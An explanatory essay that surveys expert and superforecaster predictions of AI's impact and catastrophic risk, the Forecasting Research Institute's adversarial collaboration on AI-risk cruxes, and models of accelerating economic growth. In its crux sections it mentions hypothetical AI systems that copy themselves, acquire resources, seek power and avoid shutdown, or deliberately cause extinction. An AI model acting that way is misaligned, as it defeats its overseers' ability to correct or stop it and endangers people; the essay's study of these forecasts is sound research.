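Grace and colleagues' respondents are experts on AI, but not necessarily on economics, politics or forecasting. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), Murphy and colleagues recruited a wider group of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The panel answers a new set of questions roughly every month and is due to continue until 2028. Because many of the same people answer each time, the organisers can tell whether a change in the forecasts comes from panelists changing their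 minds or from different people answering. Panelists also write down the reasons for their answers.

The organisers ask about the size of AI's impact using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

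In April and May 2026, the average expert gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of Level 9 and an 11% chance of Level 10. Agriculture is at Level 9, so the top two levels correspond roughly to transformative AI. Their combined probability is about 35%. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the public expected less.

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

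These changes were small and went in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from credit cards to electricity counts the same as moving from electricity to agriculture. If the real steps get larger towards the top, as they do on the earthquake scale this one is named after, the mean level is a poor guide to the average size of the impact, because most of that average would come from the small chance of Level 10.

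The scale doesn't measure whether the impact is good. A panelist who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to cause a world war could both choose Level 9.

### Harms and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The organisers asked for forecasts of AI's good and bad effects under different scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

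In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panel about AI catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity. In June and July, it asked about possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes this second round. The table gives the median expert's forecasts from both rounds.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
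|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress is associated with both the best and the worst forecasts. The median expert expects life expectancy for Americans born in 2100 to be ten years higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but also considers a catastrophe before then five times as likely.

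Experts also expect faster growth if AI progress is rapid, though mostly in rich countries. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades, and under rapid progress the median expert expects 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025. Even under rapid progress, the median forecast for them in 2050 is close to 6%, about the same rate as in the 2000s. Some panelists thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the route by which poorer countries have usually developed.

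Panelists also had doubts about the health gains. Many pointed out that people still die of tuberculosis and malaria largely because of poverty and weak health systems, which a new drug doesn't fix. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty itself.

Almost none of this shows up in the forecasts of life satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6 whichever scenario they considered, and none was above 6.1. Panelists noted that the average had hardly moved through the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and the recent inflation, so a flat forecast is a reasonable extension of the trend. It is weaker evidence that AI won't make lives better, because if people judge their lives by comparison with those around them, a health gain shared by everyone might not change their answers.

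Some harms, such as democracies becoming authoritarian, wouldn't appear in figures for deaths or income. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in that group to stay at about two (China and Russia).

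### Why the gap is not the effect of speed

As with the 2023 forecasts about an international pause, the worlds with faster and slower AI progress probably differ in more than speed. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 2%.

The panel's medians, a 10% chance of catastrophe given rapid AI progress and 2% given slow progress, could be right even if speed had no effect on the risk. Suppose that half of all possible futures contain a fierce race between governments, and that the chance of catastrophe is 11% in those futures and 1% in the others, however fast AI progresses. Suppose also that progress is rapid in 90% of racing futures and 10% of the others, and slow in the rest. Then the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% given rapid progress, and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% given slow progress.

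The example works only because the link between racing and speed is so strong. If rapid progress occurred in eight in ten racing futures and two in ten of the others, no pair of risks could produce both figures. So I don't expect a hidden difference of this kind to explain the whole gap. Panelists on both sides argued that speed itself adds risk because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. The gap could also understate the effect of speed. If AI turns out to be easy to control, companies may be more willing to let it do their research, which would make rapid progress more common in the safer futures.

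The scenarios differ in how capable AI is in 2030 as well as in how quickly it got there. A law that delayed the rapid scenario from 2030 to 2035 would produce neither of the worlds the panel considered. The 2% may partly reflect a belief that if AI is still only an assistant in 2030, it will remain one for a long time. The same applies to the benefits, so we can't conclude that a slowdown would deprive Americans of ten years of life expectancy either.

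### What economists expect from rapid progress

Economists expect rapid AI progress to add surprisingly little to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a rapid scenario, in which it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days.

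The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year with no assumption about AI progress, and by 3.5% a year under rapid progress, in which machines could do a chief executive's job. At the higher rate, the economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger ($54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion). That rate would be a return to the growth of the 1990s, as the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001.

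Their written reasons help explain this. Some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after businesses began to use them. Others expected the need to build power plants, chips and data centres to slow AI, or thought that an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration would offset part of the gain. They also expected that, if AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of that fall, or ten million jobs.

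There is also wide uncertainty around the median. The economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. Growth of 7% would double the economy about every ten years. Growth of 1% would be slower than today's, and some economists said social collapse, war or mass withdrawal from work could cause it.

Other groups gave somewhat higher medians. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the working paper on the same survey, reports an expert forecast of around 4% under rapid progress. LEAP's experts later gave 5% for advanced economies as a whole. The differences could come from the countries covered, who answered, or the months of AI progress between forecasts.

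The working paper also separates the experts' disagreement about how fast AI will improve from their disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the disagreement was about the economic effects. This resembles the 2023 study of AI risk, in which both camps expected very capable AI but disagreed about whether it would be dangerous. If this pattern holds more generally, AI's progress on tests will settle less of the argument than one might hope.

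### How much depends on the wording

The reported chance of an AI disaster depends heavily on what counts as a disaster. In one round, LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the same round, they put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition and gets a different answer. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. They spread their probabilities over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more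 than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming practical safety measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

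These figures are much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, perhaps mostly because the definitions differ. LEAP's catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people if it happened today. In the Delphi study, $100 billion in losses was enough, the same sum LEAP used for what it called a smaller-scale event. Fraud alone might come close to that sum. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

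Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below it. They also note that their examples of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

We also can't combine the risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

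The table compares these questions with three versions of an extinction question that Grace and colleagues gave to different groups of researchers in 2023. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
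| Grace and colleagues' researchers | The same | Next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| LEAP experts | AI event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
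| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm | By late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The results depend almost as much on which average is reported as on which event is asked about. On the first question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Comparing the means from Saeri and colleagues with the medians from LEAP therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

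The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. Human extinction caused by losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet the group asked about loss of control gave a mean probability three points higher. With samples of 661 and 1,321 people, that gap is unlikely to be chance. It plausibly arose because naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes the disaster easier to imagine. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's estimates are not very firm, since they were higher for the narrower event.

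Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. One would expect these dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The answer format also mattered. On the task question, researchers who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for several fixed years implied 34 years.

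Questions that ask for agreement instead of a number are even harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Someone who thought the chance was 2% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed.

The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had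 passed since the researchers' survey. Any of these could have raised the answers, but self-selection seems the most likely main cause.

### When panelists predict one another's answers

We would need to know how likely slow and rapid progress are to combine LEAP's forecasts for the two scenarios into one overall risk. The panel's first round seemed to provide this. The average expert's figures were 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported them as the chances of the two scenarios.

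The question was actually what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report.

The difference is easy to miss because different beliefs can lead to the same answer. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most panelists will choose it. Another might expect the panel to be unanimous, with a 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid. He also answers 23%, because that is the average share he expects. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which of these the panelists had in mind, so multiplying the 10% risk of catastrophe by 23% doesn't give a meaningful number.

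A vote is still a sensible way to settle a question that no official statistic will answer. The panel's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also relies on a vote, but here experts gave the probability that more than half of panelists will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The median answer was 80%, which is a forecast of the panel's opinion and does not directly measure what AI will be able to do.

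### Disagreement that a larger survey would not remove

Surveys are good evidence of what experts believe. Grace and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that only a few researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and LEAP can show whether opinion moves after a surprise, such as a mathematical proof that comes earlier than expected. Surveys are much weaker evidence of what will happen, because the respondents have mostly read the same papers and seen the same products, and can all be wrong in the same direction, as they were about the speed of AI progress.

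The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so it measured average opinion more precisely, but individual researchers' forecasts were no closer together. In LEAP's first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

That disagreement has little to do with profession. Of 408 comparisons between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

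## Experiments on why forecasters disagree about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It followed the 2022 tournament, where months of discussion had barely changed anyone's mind. Some readers of the results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore gave a smaller group more time and help, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would distinguish a good path from a bad one. The journal version is Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

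### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

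Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Afterwards, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so the news may have influenced them more than the sceptics did.

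Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The one notable exception, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, was that the sceptics left out the concerned participants' argument that humanity survives only if many things go right.

Adversaries often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had led them or their opponent to shift beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

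### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated each person's implied chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

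They scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The formula is

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q. An event scores well only if it is reasonably likely and would also change the person's estimate a good deal.

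Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance. She will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if the crux event happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The highest possible score would go to a question that told her for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. The formula gives this crux about 2% of that score, which was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

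A sceptic can expect her estimate to move even less. If she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a question. It is negative if they should expect the disagreement to grow.

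### The strongest crux and how much it would settle

The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The second-ranked crux was the best for seven pairs.

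The table gives each group's median forecast for some of the cruxes, and the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by about 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.35% smaller |
| A robot controlled by AI assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
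| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% smaller |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
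| The United States adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 7.1% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The top figure comes from two participants, identified by aliases: Blake, a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 0.20% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant who gave it 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will barely move, so they will disagree more. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's will fall to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of finding them at about 22%, between the two participants' forecasts. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than at the start. The 5.35% in the table is slightly higher because it uses a logarithmic measure of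 disagreement.

So the crux would reduce disagreement mainly if evaluators did not find these abilities. If they did, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. Some pairs expected the answer to reduce their disagreement more. For one sceptic at 1.1% and one concerned participant at 30%, it would remove about 23% of the disagreement.

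The crux about safety researchers would divide the two groups because only the concerned participants trust those researchers. If three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group presumably thought that people like themselves would change their minds only for a good reason.

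Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would learn anything about catastrophe from finding out whether US growth averaged at least 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government required tests of AI systems before release. But with only 22 people, many of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance.

### Why one warning sign leaves people far apart

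Bayes' rule explains why even good evidence can leave a large gap between forecasters. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Under the rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

Suppose that a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster at 20% both see a warning sign that is four times as likely on a path to catastrophe as on a safe path. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:832 to 1:208, or about 0.5%. The concerned forecaster's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to nearly 50. The sceptic would need five independent warning signs of this strength to go above 50%, and by then the concerned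 forecaster would be above 99%.

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If this sign had a 40% chance of appearing on the bad path and a 10% chance on the good one, its absence would lower the sceptic's probability to 0.08% and the concerned forecaster's to about 14%. The gap between them would then be smaller than at the start, much as it was for Blake and Yael.

This example assumes that both people agree on what the evidence means, but participants in the study often disagreed about that. They also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both groups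 in the study were split on this question, so even people who agreed about the size of AI's impact could disagree about whether it was good or bad.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the Lex Fridman podcast's debates about AI risk, separates factual premises from causal, moral and definitional ones. Growth statistics could settle the factual part of this dispute, but people would still disagree about what that growth would cause.

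### Conditional trees

The best cruxes may close so little of the gap because nobody has yet found the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's estimate of the probability of a final outcome, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The tree branches at earlier events, such as one in 2030 and another in 2050, and gives a revised estimate at the end of each branch.

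The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that were reasonably likely and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones, and 11 experts answered a few each.

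The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher value of information than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Most of the popular questions were about AI's capabilities and its social or economic effects, and few were about the harms that the experts considered most telling.

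For 2030, both groups' top question was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, the superforecasters thought such an event would make extinction 13.4 times as likely, and the experts thought 1.9 times. Multiplying their average starting estimates of 0.25% and 16.8% by those figures gives about 3% and 32%. The gap between the groups would shrink as a ratio but grow in percentage points.

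The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It received 6.34% of the maximum score, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. But the score doesn't account for how much time is left to act. Mass deaths are informative partly because the disaster has already begun, so someone who wants early warning might prefer a weaker sign that comes sooner.

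These results come from very few people. The eight superforecasters had all been sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, and 13 of the 21 experts interviewed thought the risk of extinction was above 10%. One person's strong opinion could be enough to rank a question first. The quick first round also screened questions poorly, because a question picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the most informative questions to the public, which could give a larger sample.

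### Severe harms over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on whether AI would ever do severe harm than on whether it would do so this century. The table gives their median forecasts for a list of outcomes including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The figures for the periods don't add up to the totals because each is a separate median.

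| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected very capable AI this century, but they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might decide not to use such AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

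The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.02%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about some other harms. For example, they gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%.

Agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that either group is right, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. But it shows that the sceptics weren't dismissing the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

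### Different pictures of how the world changes

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely turn out to be right. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents.

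Each group also thought that the other's prediction required a long chain of events. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction required six steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk would be under 2%. If survival required all six of a set of safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones had held, the risk would be about 74%. Both calculations are correct, so the result depends on which outcome someone treats as the default.

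The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that they had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. I think the first point explains well why the groups argue differently, but the second is still a reason to be cautious about the concerned group's numbers.

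### The cruxes in late 2026

Nearly all the cruxes run until 2030, so it is too early for any of those to resolve "no", but one seems to have resolved "yes". Participants had forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the mathematician David Hilbert's unsolved problems, or a Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so the November 2026 proof appears to qualify, although a panel decides under the rules.

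The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so the less worried group had expected more from AI in mathematics. Neither group thought the result would change their estimates of catastrophe much. In 2023, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. It is unclear whether any of the 22 participants has changed an estimate because of the proof, but by their own account they had little reason to.

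A "yes" on the strongest crux would matter more, but people might argue about whether it had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the website LessWrong found the wording ambiguous and thought one version of the test would be much harder than the others because it would take a team of human engineers to do.

People may also be bad at predicting how events would change their forecasts. When participants spent ten minutes considering whether AI would cause two deadly or costly disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median concerned participant expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if it did. After about an hour's thought, that figure was 17%, which was lower than the group's initial forecast. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because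 policymakers had begun to take notice.

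## What the history of economic growth can and cannot predict

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Economic growth in rich countries fits that assumption fairly well. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up enormously. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Some researchers infer from this record that growth could accelerate sharply again this century, most plausibly because of AI.

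### People, ideas and more people

The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. A better plough takes the same effort to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. A larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use each of them. Better farming then feeds a larger population, which produces still more inventions.

Kremer (1993) modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population is always as large as technology can support, so it grows in step with technology. Together, these assumptions imply that population's growth rate is proportional to its size. A population of two billion should grow at twice the percentage rate of a population of one billion.

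The population estimates Kremer used broadly fit this pattern. They show growth of less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole record, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so presumably more people to begin with, developed technology faster. This comparison depends less on the dating of ancient population changes, but there were only a handful of such regions.

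A growth rate that rises with size can produce impossible forecasts. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were presumably joking, and that day has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half, according to Open Philanthropy, because people have had fewer children as they became richer. Kremer's fuller model allows for this change.

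### Growth as a series of jumps

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In his preferred version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming, and the industrial economy is moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth in each period is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before, so another jump of the same size would produce an economy that doubles about every two weeks.

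That figure comes from very few past jumps and depends on how Hanson divides up history. A different formula he used, with four modes, gave a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The timing of the next jump is no more certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes, his preferred version would have put the next jump in 1976 or 1996.

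The preferred version of Hanson's model also overestimated growth, even without another jump. It had the industrial mode overtaking the farming mode in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, but world output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

### The growth equation

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, went back to continuous acceleration but modelled output instead of population. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

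g = sY^B

where g is the growth rate of the world economy, Y is its output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth rises with size. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential, at the same percentage rate for ever.

The equation also gives a date for infinite output (the "singularity"). Output increases each year by its growth rate times its size, so dY/dt = sY^(1+B). The trick is to follow Y^(−B), which gets smaller as the economy gets larger. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt, and substituting for dY/dt leaves just −sB. So Y^(−B) falls in a straight line. If output today is Y₀, the line reaches zero, and output reaches infinity, after

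T = Y₀^(−B) / (sB)

years. Today's growth rate is g₀ = sY₀^B, so this simplifies to

T = 1 / (B × g₀).

The table shows what happens if the economy is growing by 3% a year today.

| B | Growth rate once the economy has doubled | Years until infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
| 0 | 3% | Never |

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from figures for world output since 10,000 BCE. His median date for output to become infinite was 2047. That is 28 years after his data end, compared with 61 years in the table. The wait is shorter because his fitted curve implies faster growth for an economy of today's size than the actual rate. With B at 0.55, a wait of 28 years requires current growth of about 6.5%. Starting the same equation from 3% growth in 2019 moves the date to about 2080.

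The full model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that can delay or hasten growth. Roodman had hoped these shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from output in 2019, the model gave a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never reach infinity. This number measures only uncertainty inside the model, not confidence about the world. Different data can give very different results. The model's median date for the explosion is 2175 when it is fitted to population alone, but the typical explosion comes before 6600 BCE when it is fitted to output per person.

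### Why nobody expects infinite output

Most economic models avoid predicting infinite output by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens to the economy. The economist Robert Solow, whose model is the standard example, objected to forecasts that a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But societies invest more in research as they get richer. When Roodman let output affect technology and every other input, steady growth almost never occurred, and under plausible assumptions growth usually became explosive.

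A simple example from Open Philanthropy's account of his work shows why. Suppose an economy produces one unit of output a year. If it doubles its workers, factories and skills over a generation, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, so that the same inputs produce twice as much, output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple everything, which multiplies output by nine, to 36 units. The growth rate rises because a new idea makes all the other inputs more productive.

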